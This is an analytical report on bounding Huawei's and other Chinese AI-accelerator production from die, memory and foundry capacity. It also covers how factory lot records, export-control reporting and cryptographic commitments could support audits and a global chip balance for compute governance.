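Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024 through a front company, Sophgo. The two figures are fairly consistent. An Ascend 910C die covers about 665 mm², so a wafer has room for 76. If 70% worked, 2.9 million dies would take about 54,500 wafers, and $500 million would buy that many at about $9,200 each. That is roughly half the price of a 5 nm wafer, which is plausible for an older process.

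This purchase was too small to spot in TSMC's revenue, at little more than 1% of what TSMC earned from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers that year. An analyst who counted only dies made in China would have missed enough dies for 1.45 million 910Cs.

The other source is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call these figures conservative. They also write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. That can't be right, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.5 million dies even if every one works, though millions a year would be plausible.

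The share of SMIC's dies that work is disputed. Patel and colleagues call its yields poor and expect them to improve. Epoch AI gives an illustration, not based on SMIC data, in which 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. In the simplest yield model, that means 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies this defect density to Huawei's accelerators and assumes that no dies with defects are sold.

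| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | About 665 mm² | About 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 76 | 137 |
| Share without defects | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 13 | 48 |
| Accelerators per wafer, at two dies each | 6–7 | 24 |

The Ascend 950, Huawei's main new product for 2026, has smaller dies, probably to improve yield, according to Epoch AI. At this defect density, the smaller dies would give Huawei more than three times as many accelerators per wafer.

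Even with these low yields, SMIC's capacity sets only a loose limit on accelerator production. At 45,000 wafers a month for a full year, SMIC could make about 7 million good 910C dies. But it also makes phone processors and other companies' accelerators, and no outsider knows the split. Patel and colleagues expected its 2025 output to be enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies. At 13 good dies per wafer, that would take about a third of SMIC's capacity. They say Ascend gets a relatively low share of that capacity, so they must be assuming a better yield than the illustration does.

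A bound based on SMIC alone could still be too low, because Huawei is building its own factories. Patel and colleagues cite reports that those factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026.

### The memory stockpile

Most of China's HBM came from Samsung. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks directly to China, including 7 million in December 2024 alone. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December, which gave buyers four weeks to stock up. Other suppliers and routes bring the total to about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs before losses.

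Epoch AI's figures for world HBM supply provide a partial check on the figure of 7 million stacks. In the last quarter of 2024, the four US designers it tracks left 36% of supply unaccounted for, or about $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion. Epoch AI assumes 16 GB per stack and a price of $12 to $15 per gigabyte, so 7 million stacks would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, which is half to almost two-thirds of the unaccounted-for amount. In the next quarter, with the controls in force, that amount fell to $940 million, or 15% of supply.

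The stockpiling is therefore consistent with the 36% residual, but the 36% alone would not have been evidence of it, because the residual was between 32% and 36% of supply throughout 2024. In dollars, the residual grew by only about $1 billion between the third and fourth quarters, less than the estimated cost of the December shipments. Either other buyers bought less than before, or Chinese companies were already stockpiling in the third quarter.

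The residual is more useful as an upper limit. At $12 per gigabyte, $2.65 billion would buy almost 14 million stacks. If Epoch AI's supply and demand figures are right, Chinese companies could not have bought more than that in the quarter, even counting hidden purchases.

### Which input ran out first in 2025?

To estimate what Huawei could have made in 2025, we first subtract the dies and memory stacks it used in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 400,000 to 450,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs that year. If we take the higher figure and assume, as Epoch AI does, that 20% of packages fail, Huawei used about 690,000 dies and 2.75 million stacks. The table shows how many 910Cs Huawei could have made with the rest if it had received the whole memory stockpile.

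| Input | Available for 2025 | Enough for, after packaging losses |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies only | 2.2 million | 880,000 910Cs |
| TSMC and SMIC dies | 4.7 million | 1.9 million 910Cs |
| HBM stacks | 10.25 million | 1.0 million 910Cs |

If SMIC made more than about 350,000 dies, let alone 2.5 million, memory runs out before logic. Below that threshold, logic runs out first. At 13 good dies per wafer, 350,000 dies would take only 5% of SMIC's yearly capacity, so memory was probably the limiting input. Patel and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and they note that in trade talks China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography tools. There seems to be no public figure for the third input, China's advanced packaging capacity.

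Both models use four memory stacks per die, so the same input runs out whatever the mix of products. The number of accelerators does depend on the mix, since the same memory could equip 2 million 910Bs. A ceiling of about 2 million dies in finished packages is therefore safer than one stated in accelerators. The highest estimate is 805,000 accelerators, which would contain 1.46 million dies.

The ceiling also depends on how much of the memory stockpile went to Huawei. Epoch AI assumes 80%, which lowers the ceiling to about 770,000 910Cs, or 1.5 million dies, barely more than Patel and colleagues' total.

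These figures can't establish how much SMIC contributed. Patel and colleagues' combined totals for 2024 and 2025 would have required about 2.5 million dies, including packaging losses. TSMC supplied more than that, so Huawei could have made all of those accelerators without SMIC dies. McGuire suspects it used TSMC dies for most of them. A teardown cited by Epoch AI partly supports him. It found a TSMC die and Korean memory in the 910C, but a teardown covers very few units.

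If Huawei made only 200,000 910Cs in 2025, it used about 2 million memory stacks and kept about 8 million for later, enough for another 800,000 accelerators. A low total for 2025 therefore raises the upper limit on production in 2026. For a producer with a large stockpile, a cumulative limit over several years is more reliable than an annual one.

### How Huawei got round the memory limit

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China's foreign HBM to run out by the end of the year. They forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, and that Huawei would therefore make fewer accelerators than in 2025. Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship that many.

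| Model | Memory | Units in 2026 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Not HBM; probably similar to phone memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of these accelerators don't use HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei designed two versions of the same processor, the 950PR for reading prompts and the 950DT for generating answers. An inspector who relied on the HBM supply would have capped the year's production at 750,000, half of what Epoch AI expects. Huawei was probably responding to scarcity rather than hiding production, but the effect on the bound is the same.

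The evidence behind the rows varies in quality. The 750,000 comes from a reported plan, not from evidence of output. Epoch AI infers the 950PR's memory type from the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph that shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. It estimates the remaining stockpile by taking 80% of 13 million stacks and subtracting what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 910Cs. Smuggled memory accounts for the other 150,000, an estimate that Epoch AI bases on unexplained revenue jumps at two Samsung distributors and calls highly speculative.

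The estimate for Chinese-made HBM is very sensitive to timing. According to SemiAnalysis, CXMT's wafer starts for HBM rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate by a factor of four, from enough Chinese HBM for almost a million 950DTs to enough for 240,000.

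One customer could take a large share of that supply. TechNode (2026) reports that the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's production capacity. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs made in 2026 have 96 GB of memory each. If DeepSeek wants the 144 GB version, its order would require at least 23 million GB of memory, as much as all 240,000 of the 96 GB version.

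### Epoch AI's projection to 2031

For later years, Epoch AI first estimates what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM. In this scenario, CXMT's wafer starts for HBM reach 100,000 a month in 2028, and Huawei's share of the resulting memory falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers grow. Huawei could then make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI assumes that memory is still what limits production until then, so the figures are only upper bounds if packaging or logic runs out first.

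The projection for 2030 is much rougher. If China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100e that year. Epoch AI calls this scenario optimistic, and it had to guess the specifications of the accelerator used in the projection.

From 2030, Huawei plans to stack logic dies on top of each other in its accelerators, a technique it calls LogicFolding. By 2031, it hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by stacking 5 nm-class layers. Stacking would also change the logic bound, because a two-layer processor needs two working dies instead of one. In Epoch AI's illustration, 12% of 800 mm² dies work, so only about 1% of two-layer stacks made from untested dies would work. Memory may no longer be the scarcest input by the time Huawei adopts stacking.

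### Cambricon's production figure

Cambricon also relies on SMIC, but it is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange and, unlike Huawei, publishes how many units it produces and sells. In 2025 it produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436 across all product lines, according to its annual report. From the growth rates in the same report, Epoch AI calculates that it produced about 25,000 units and sold about 38,900 in 2024.

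Over the two years, Cambricon sold about 3,700 more units than it made, so it must have started 2024 with at least that many in stock. Epoch AI instead treats all 25,000 units produced in 2024 as Siyuan 590 accelerators and attributes that year's extra 13,900 sales to cheap chips for other devices. Outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s support this, but the production figure should include the cheap chips too, so some of the extra sales may have come from stock.

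The disclosure also helps estimate memory use. A Siyuan 590 has 80 GB of HBM, or five 16 GB stacks. If all the units made in 2025 were 590s and 20% of packages failed, Cambricon would have used about 800,000 stacks. That is less than a third of the 2.6 million stacks that Epoch AI's 80% assumption leaves for companies other than Huawei.

Cambricon's plans for 2026 are harder to reconcile with the HBM supply. Bloomberg reported that the company aimed to make 500,000 accelerators, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's share leaves about 7 million GB of Chinese HBM, enough for roughly 85,000 Siyuan 590s. To make 300,000, Cambricon would need stockpiled or smuggled HBM, a larger share of CXMT's output, or a design that uses less HBM.

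Other Chinese designers add nearly as many accelerators as Huawei but much less computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 1.2 million accelerators from nine of these companies, led by Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head with 470,000. Together they provide about 200,000 H100e, while the 1.25 million accelerators it attributes to Huawei provide 700,000. ChinaTalk takes its Huawei numbers from Epoch AI, so its total isn't an independent check on them.

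### Counting from the other end

Accelerators found in use at data centres set a minimum for how many exist, whereas a production ceiling sets the maximum. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100s and 170 MW of power for computing equipment. The campus would hold about 100,000 accelerators if all were 910Cs, or about 250,000 if all were 910Bs.

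*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes Horinger as one of China's largest AI data centres. It holds only about 11% of the 710,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Huawei produced in 2024 and 2025. If Huawei had made just 200,000 910Cs in 2025, the share would be about 24%. Both shares are plausible for a flagship site, so inspectors would also have to find most of the other sites to determine which production total is right.

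The estimate is also not fully independent of production figures, because Epoch AI bases it partly on which chips were available, along with satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures. Cooling equipment shows how much heat a building can remove, not how many accelerators are inside. Cottier and Bye put the campus's capacity for AI at up to 286 MW, two-thirds more than the 170 MW in Epoch AI's directory entry. If accelerators filled all 286 MW at the same efficiency, the campus would hold about 136,000 H100e.

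*Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports a larger claim by Huawei, that customers have more than 1,000 Ascend supernodes, groups of accelerators that work as one computer. The first large version, CloudMatrix 384, has 384 Ascend 910C accelerators. A thousand of those systems would contain 384,000 accelerators, but the report doesn't give the supernodes' sizes or delivery dates. The claim would be compatible with 200,000 accelerators in 2025 if most of the supernodes arrived in 2026.

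### The case for lower totals

McGuire has the best argument for a low figure. On Huawei's roadmap, both versions of the 950 have less processing power than the 910C they follow. A company that could make large dies in quantity would be unlikely to release a weaker flagship, so he infers that SMIC may have made few 910C dies or none. He assumes 400,000 910Cs for 2025 in his main scenario and 800,000 in a deliberately aggressive one. The higher figure is about what Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI consider most likely.

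The argument is persuasive about SMIC but less so about the 2025 total, because Huawei had enough TSMC dies and Korean memory to make 800,000 accelerators that year without SMIC. A total of 200,000 would mean Huawei left most of its memory unused despite strong demand for its products, unless the figure covers only accelerators with Chinese parts. A total between 600,000 and 800,000 seems more likely, although the main evidence for the upper end comes from one research firm.

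The case for a low total in 2026 is stronger. Epoch AI's 1.5 million includes 320,000 950DTs, which Huawei scheduled for the fourth quarter, and 150,000 910Cs that depend on Epoch's guess about smuggled memory. Without these chips, the total would be about 1 million. Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu said in September that "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Although Xu has a commercial reason to describe demand as strong, he has no obvious reason to invent a capacity shortage.

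### The case for higher totals

The known inputs are a minimum. The TSMC dies reached Huawei through a front company. Patel and colleagues also describe how two companies shipped HBM to China attached to chips that didn't work, apparently so that buyers could recover the memory. Similar schemes may still be running. Huawei's own factories could add logic dies that no estimate of SMIC's capacity includes, and CXMT could move more of its lines to HBM. CXMT makes about 250,000 memory wafers a month, and Patel and colleagues think less than half of that capacity would be enough for tens of millions of HBM stacks once the company has the right tools.

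Huawei's latest plans also suggest that it expects more memory. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the company has brought forward the Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter, although production bottlenecks remain. Tom's Hardware lists the chip with 288 GB of memory, three times as much as the smaller 950DT, so Huawei could make only a third as many 960DTs with the same supply of HBM.

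## What factory records could an auditor check?

Outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four, but Huawei presumably knows the exact number. Chip factories log what happens to every wafer and die so that engineers can trace a failed chip to its wafer and the machines that processed it. An auditor who could read these logs could count production directly instead of inferring it from capacity or prices. However, the company under audit writes the logs, and they contain yield data that it wants to keep secret.

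### One die from wafer to board

Suppose an auditor wants to trace one accelerator like the H100, with a single logic die and five HBM stacks. A typical trail has these steps:

1. A blank wafer arrives with its supplier's code on the back. The factory assigns it to a lot, a group of up to 25 wafers that travel together in a sealed carrier. A manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that routes lots from machine to machine, logs the tool, recipe and time at every step.
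2. When the wafer is complete, a tester touches each die with fine probes, records the measurements and sorts the die into a numbered bin. The results form a wafer map, a grid with the bin of every die.
3. A tester burns an identifier into tiny fuses on the die. It usually encodes the lot, the wafer and the die's row and column, so anyone who can read the fuses can find the die's place on the map.
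4. After dicing, a machine uses the map to pick out the good dies and places them on an interposer beside the HBM. Each stack has its own electronic serial number, which includes the manufacturer and the week of production.
5. The finished package gets a serial number, often as a code on its lid. The final tester reads the fuses and stores the results under that number.
6. The board maker links the package number to a board number, and shipping documents list the product, quantity and recipient.

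An auditor should pay most attention to the packaging steps, where a package number replaces the die's wafer position as its identifier. Without a record linking the two, an auditor could count packages and good dies but couldn't tell which die went into which package.

SEMI, the industry association for chip-manufacturing equipment and materials, publishes voluntary standards for many of these records:

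| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| SEMI T7 | The two-dimensional code on the back of a wafer |
| SEMI E90 | How a machine reports the location and processing status of each wafer |
| SEMI E142 | Maps of wafers, trays and other carriers, with data for each position |
| SEMI T23 | Tracing a single device through the supply chain |
| SEMI T20 | Authenticating products through unique codes |

E142 and T23 are the most useful for this purpose because they cover individual devices. The standards specify data and formats, but they don't ensure that the data is accurate. TSMC doesn't seem to have published how completely it links these records for accelerators.

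### Reconciling one lot

The auditor's basic test is that every die must be somewhere:

$$\text{dies probed} = \text{shipped} + \text{in stock} + \text{in process} + \text{scrapped}$$

Here is an invented lot of 25 wafers, with 60 dies on each, after the maker has finished processing it:

| Step | In | Out | Where the rest went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | 25 wafers | 24 wafers | 1 broke |
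| Wafer testing | 1,440 dies | 1,037 dies | 403 failed |
| Dicing and inspection | 1,037 dies | 1,025 dies | 12 damaged |
| Release to packaging | 1,025 dies | 1,000 dies | 25 in the die bank |
| Packaging and final test | 1,000 packages | 970 packages | 30 failed |
| Shipping | 970 packages | 940 packages | 20 in stock, 10 destroyed in reliability tests |

The maker shipped 940 accelerators from 1,440 dies. Of the other 500 dies, it scrapped 455 and still has 45 in stock, so the records account for every die. The auditor would then count the 45 dies in stock, look for the pieces of the broken wafer, and compare the shipments with customers' delivery records.

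An auditor can also check the memory count. A thousand packages use 5,000 HBM stacks, including 150 in packages that failed. The memory maker's sales, adjusted for stacks in storage, should match the 5,000.

Following a lot also avoids the timing errors that affect quarterly estimates. The auditor doesn't need to know how long packaging takes, because the lot number connects the wafers to the packages regardless of when each step happened. Blackwell is harder to trace because a package's two logic dies may come from different lots, so the auditor has to match individual dies or reconcile many lots together.

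### Good dies in the scrap

A maker that wanted 100 undeclared accelerators could most easily hide the dies by recording them as rejects. It could record 937 good dies instead of 1,037, and the table would still balance. The recorded yield would fall from 72% to 65%, which might look odd, but yields vary from lot to lot, and an auditor has no independent knowledge of what the yield should be.

A smaller falsification over a longer period would be harder to spot. Understating yield by two percentage points over 1,000 lots would hide 28,800 dies, and the statistics would look like those of a slightly worse factory.

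An auditor could retest a random sample of dies from the scrap bin. If the 100 good dies are still there, they make up a fifth of the bin's 503 dies, and a sample of ten would have about an 89% chance of including at least one that works. With the two-point lie, only 29 of the 432 dies in the bin are good, and a sample of 20 would have about a 75% chance of including one. If the maker has removed the good dies, the auditor should find too few dies in the bin, or substitutes whose fuses don't match the wafer map.

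The hidden dies also need parts from other companies. To turn 28,800 of them into accelerators, the maker would need 144,000 HBM stacks and more than 1,000 interposer wafers, as well as package substrates and time on a tester. Suppliers' invoices are therefore a better check on scrap than the scrap records, unless the maker has a secret stockpile of memory.

Binning can cause the same problem even if every entry was accurate when made. If 5% of the dies in the example later became saleable as a cheaper product, 72 dies would return from scrap. The auditor should count rejects as stock until an independent observer has seen them destroyed, and the maker should log every die that changes bin.

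### Wafers missing from the log

A maker could instead keep whole wafers out of the MES. An auditor might look for these by comparing purchases of blank wafers with recorded wafer starts, but the comparison is too coarse for a large factory. TSMC made an estimated 2.17 million 5 nm wafers in 2025, and 0.1% of them would yield about 93,000 working H100-size dies. Factories also use blank wafers to test and calibrate machines, so a maker could easily explain a small difference.

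Machine logs are more promising. A wafer goes through lithography machines dozens of times, and through many other machines between exposures. To hide one lot of wafers, the maker would have to delete it consistently from the logs of all these machines, and equipment suppliers may hold copies of some of the data for maintenance. An auditor could also check the total number of exposures against the number of wafers the factory declares.

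An auditor could detect a secret product by finding an undeclared set of masks in the factory's purchase records, since a new chip needs a new set. But a factory can print thousands of wafers with one set, so the auditor can't use mask purchases to determine how many wafers it made. For that, the auditor would need a log of how often the factory used each mask.

### False identities and second sets of books

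The code on a package lid is easy to change, and counterfeiters already grind off markings and print new ones. An identity stored in fuses is more secure because nobody can restore a blown fuse, but a factory can leave the fuses blank or give two dies the same identity. It may also be possible to blow more fuses later if the designer hasn't locked them.

Auditors could open a sample of packages, or read their identifiers electronically, and look up each die on its wafer map. A working accelerator whose die appears on the map as scrap would be strong evidence of cheating. Auditors could also check the serial numbers of the HBM stacks with the memory maker, so to cheat, the accelerator maker would have to falsify another company's records as well as its own.

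Copied identities are harder to catch. If the maker gives a hidden accelerator the identity of a declared one, the auditors will notice the duplicate only if they read both. If they read a random tenth of all accelerators, they have a 1% chance of catching any given pair, but with 100 pairs the chance of catching at least one is about 63%. The sample would also miss any accelerators at a secret site.

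The most general problem is that the maker could keep one set of books for itself and another for the auditor. Every useful check on this depends on someone outside the maker's control, such as a supplier, packaging company, customer or employee. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking claims about chip production, and note that these methods have strong precedents.

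Accurate factory records can also mislead an auditor if a customer has lied about who will receive the chips. When Huawei obtained dies through Sophgo, TSMC could have accounted for every wafer in every lot and still not known where the dies would end up.

### What the US foundry rule collects

The United States already requires foundries to report some production data, though the aim is to prevent diversion rather than to count accelerators. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, set this requirement in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, with compliance due from 31 January.

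Under the rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or finer process, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre chip. They need a licence to export it unless they overcome the presumption. They can do this if, for example, the chip comes from an approved designer, which the US government has vetted, or an authorized designer, which meets conditions on where it is headquartered and agrees to supply information for reports.

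Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit is 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The packager calculates the total by multiplying each die's area by the transistor density of its manufacturing process and adding the results. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, 30 billion corresponds to 300 mm² of logic, while an H100-size die would have about 81 billion.

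The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the process and transistor count because foundries and packagers can verify them. Performance is harder to judge, even from a design file, and some contracts forbid foundries from analysing those files.

Foundries must report every quarter on the chips they make for authorized designers if the chips are in the restricted class or the foundry must presume they are. Each report names the designer and lists product names, model numbers where known, and the quantity sold. It comes with a questionnaire on whether the designer is legitimate. The first report was due by 31 May 2025. The rule's preamble doesn't mention wafer starts, yields or scrap. It also gives no unit for the quantity, so a foundry that sold all the finished wafers from the example lot might report 24 wafers or 1,440 dies.

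The quarterly reports don't cover approved designers, which is a more serious gap for anyone counting accelerators. The original list of 33 includes Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Microsoft, Meta and Cerebras, so the reports leave out nearly all US-designed accelerators. Approved packaging companies must attest to what kind of chip they packaged, but they don't have to report how many.

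### Is the rule still in force?

The rule's legal basis was in doubt for much of 2025 and 2026. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In August 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to the Bureau that foundries might conclude the foundry rule had lapsed too. He added that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following it.

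The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for authorized designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. A company that applies by then can remain authorized for another 180 days.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed most of the doubt about the legal basis. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept and tightened the foundry controls. Foundries and packagers now need a licence to export restricted chips for any designer that is neither approved nor authorized. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they can no longer rely on transistor attestations if the designer or its parent company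 is in a listed country. The list includes China, and the new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Designers elsewhere can also have trouble. Israeli companies can't become authorized, so they need approval or a licence (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC held back some shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked whether they complied. The rule may still change, because the comment period runs until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

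The November rule also requires monthly reports from companies that use an exemption to send advanced chips to US-owned customers in the five added countries. These reports are more like the shipping records an auditor would use, listing the product name and stock code, computing performance, quantity, transaction date, destination and parties involved. But they cover only a small part of the world's shipments and don't connect any chip to a wafer.

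The US rule on H200-class exports to China limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number shipped for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). An auditor could check this limit from shipping documents. Companies must also certify that they meet a condition on manufacturing capacity for US customers, and an auditor would need records of wafer allocations to check that.

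### Keeping yields confidential

Companies have a good reason to resist handing over lot records. At $17,500 per wafer, each working H100-size die costs about $407 if the yield is 72%, and $343 if it is 85%. A customer who learned the true yield could use it to negotiate a lower price, and a competitor could tell how well the process was working. Scrap records would reveal even more, because they show where in production the problems occur.

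In 2023, the US Commerce Department asked applicants for chip-factory subsidies to include expected yields in their financial projections. South Korean companies and officials objected that the request could expose trade secrets.

The simplest way to protect a company's secrets is a confidential audit, in which the auditor reads the full records at the factory but publishes only a production total or a statement that the accounts balance. Financial auditors already inspect private inventory records, but a company may not trust a promise of secrecy from an auditor employed by a government or a rival country. Publishing combined totals for several products would hide individual yields, though this doesn't help much if one customer dominates a production line.

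Cryptographic commitments could reduce how much the auditor needs to see. In the basic version, every day the maker adds a random string to each lot's record, computes a short digital fingerprint of the result, and gives the fingerprint to the auditor. The auditor can't work out the record from the fingerprint. Later, the auditor picks some lots, and the maker has to reveal their records. If the maker has altered a record since committing to it, the fingerprint will no longer match.

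Selecting lots at random deters falsification while keeping most yields private. If the maker had falsified ten lots out of 1,000, an auditor who inspected 100 would have about a 65% chance of selecting at least one false lot. Detecting the falsification would still require a physical check or a supplier's records, because a false record can have a valid fingerprint.

A more elaborate method, the Pedersen commitment, lets the auditor check the arithmetic without seeing the numbers. The maker hides a number $x$ using a random number $r$:

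$$C(x,r) = g^x h^r$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a large mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows which power of $g$ equals $h$. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their hidden numbers. For the example lot, the maker would commit separately to the 1,440 dies probed, the 940 shipped, and the 500 scrapped or in stock. Because 1,440 = 940 + 500, the powers of $g$ cancel:

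$$\frac{C(1440,r_0)}{C(940,r_1)\,C(500,r_2)} = h^{\,r_0-r_1-r_2}$$

The maker reveals only $r_0-r_1-r_2$, and the auditor checks that the two sides match. This check doesn't reveal the lot's yield, but it confirms that the lot balances. The maker also has to prove that none of the hidden numbers is negative, or it could balance the account with an entry such as −100 dies of scrap.

There seems to be no public example of anyone using commitments to audit chip production. Lot tracking, wafer maps and fused identifiers are already routine, and foundries have had reporting duties since 2025. The worldwide chip registry and supply-chain audits in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) are only proposals. A confidential audit backed by suppliers' sales records would need the least new technology, but the foundry, the chip designer and the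 memory makers would all have to give the auditor access to their records.

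## Could production bounds anchor a chip balance?

An audit of factory records would give a chip balance its most reliable production figure, but requires the factory's cooperation. Without that, inspectors would have to rely on outside estimates, which for 2025 could easily be wrong by 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than three times the size of Colossus, xAI's main computer in early 2025.

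### The entries and their evidence

For one country over one period, the gap between the books and the count is

$$G = (S_0 + P + I - X - R) - S_1$$

Here $S_0$ is the opening stock, $P$ production, $I$ imports, $X$ exports, $R$ retirements and $S_1$ the stock that inspectors find. A positive $G$ means that accelerators are missing, and a negative $G$ means that inspectors have found some that the books don't explain. For the whole world, imports and exports cancel, as long as accelerators in transit count as part of someone's stock:

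$$G_{\text{world}} = (S_0 + P - R) - S_1$$

| Entry | Evidence with cooperation | Evidence without it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Declarations and inspections | Estimated sales in earlier years |
| Production | Factory and supplier records | Input bounds and revenue |
| Imports and exports | Serial numbers at both ends | Customs records |
| Retirements | Witnessed destruction | An assumed lifespan |
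| Closing stock | Counts at each site | Satellite images and company statements |

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a small example. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a press investigation that found Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since its founding in 2023, and that Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed makes no accelerators, so unless it exported or scrapped some, about 50,000 were missing. (The hardware cost at least $4.6 billion, or $34,000 per GPU, so the import figure probably counts packages rather than dies.) The gap doesn't show where the missing GPUs were, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

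Nobody has made a similar count for the world. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the world's stock among companies, but it starts from Epoch AI's own sales estimates, so comparing it with those estimates would show no gap even if they were wrong. A real count might not need many visits at first, because Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest would be harder to count. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gave a world total of over 15 million H100e, and a percentage in Epoch AI's later smuggling report implies about 22 million at the end of 2025. If the higher figure is right, other owners had more than 6 million H100e.

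China's balance has a different weak point, which is smuggling. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Smuggling added an estimated 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That interval spans 1.3 million H100e, compared with about 400,000 for the fourfold disagreement over Huawei's 2025 output. Even a perfect count of Chinese production would therefore leave most of the uncertainty. There is also no good closing stock to check the balance against. Federal Reserve (2026) staff warn that data on Chinese computing clusters cover only verified systems and should be read as lower bounds.

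A national balance also leaves out computing that a country rents abroad. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China had about 2.8 million H100e, counting legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access. A separate estimate, based on how much computing China's AI models need, gave nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk is confident only in the order of magnitude. More than a third of the total was remote access, which leaves less than 1.9 million in China itself, close to Epoch AI's total. By November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* had lowered the estimated remote share to about a fifth, using a new model. A chip balance counts rented accelerators in the countries where they are located, so an agreement about who uses them would need a separate record.

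### Errors add up over the years

Suppose inspectors begin with an exact count of the world's AI chips, then rely on outside estimates of annual production, each with a 10% error. Production is 10 million H100e in the first year and grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate according to Epoch AI.

| Year | Production | That year's error | Total error, same direction | Total error, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
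| 1 | 10 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 25 million | 2.5 million | 3.5 million | 2.7 million |
| 3 | 62.5 million | 6.3 million | 9.8 million | 6.8 million |

Errors in the same direction could come from a mistake that recurs every year, such as a yield assumption that is always too low. Independent errors partly cancel. The total error never exceeds 10% of all the accelerators made, but if the errors point the same way, the number of accelerators it could hide grows almost tenfold in two years.

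A new count of the declared stock would remove past errors in trade and retirements. It wouldn't help with accelerators that a maker had hidden in earlier years, because those are in neither the books nor the count. To limit that hidden stock, $U$, inspectors have to add up the room for undeclared production in every year:

$$U \le \sum_t (B_t - P_t)$$

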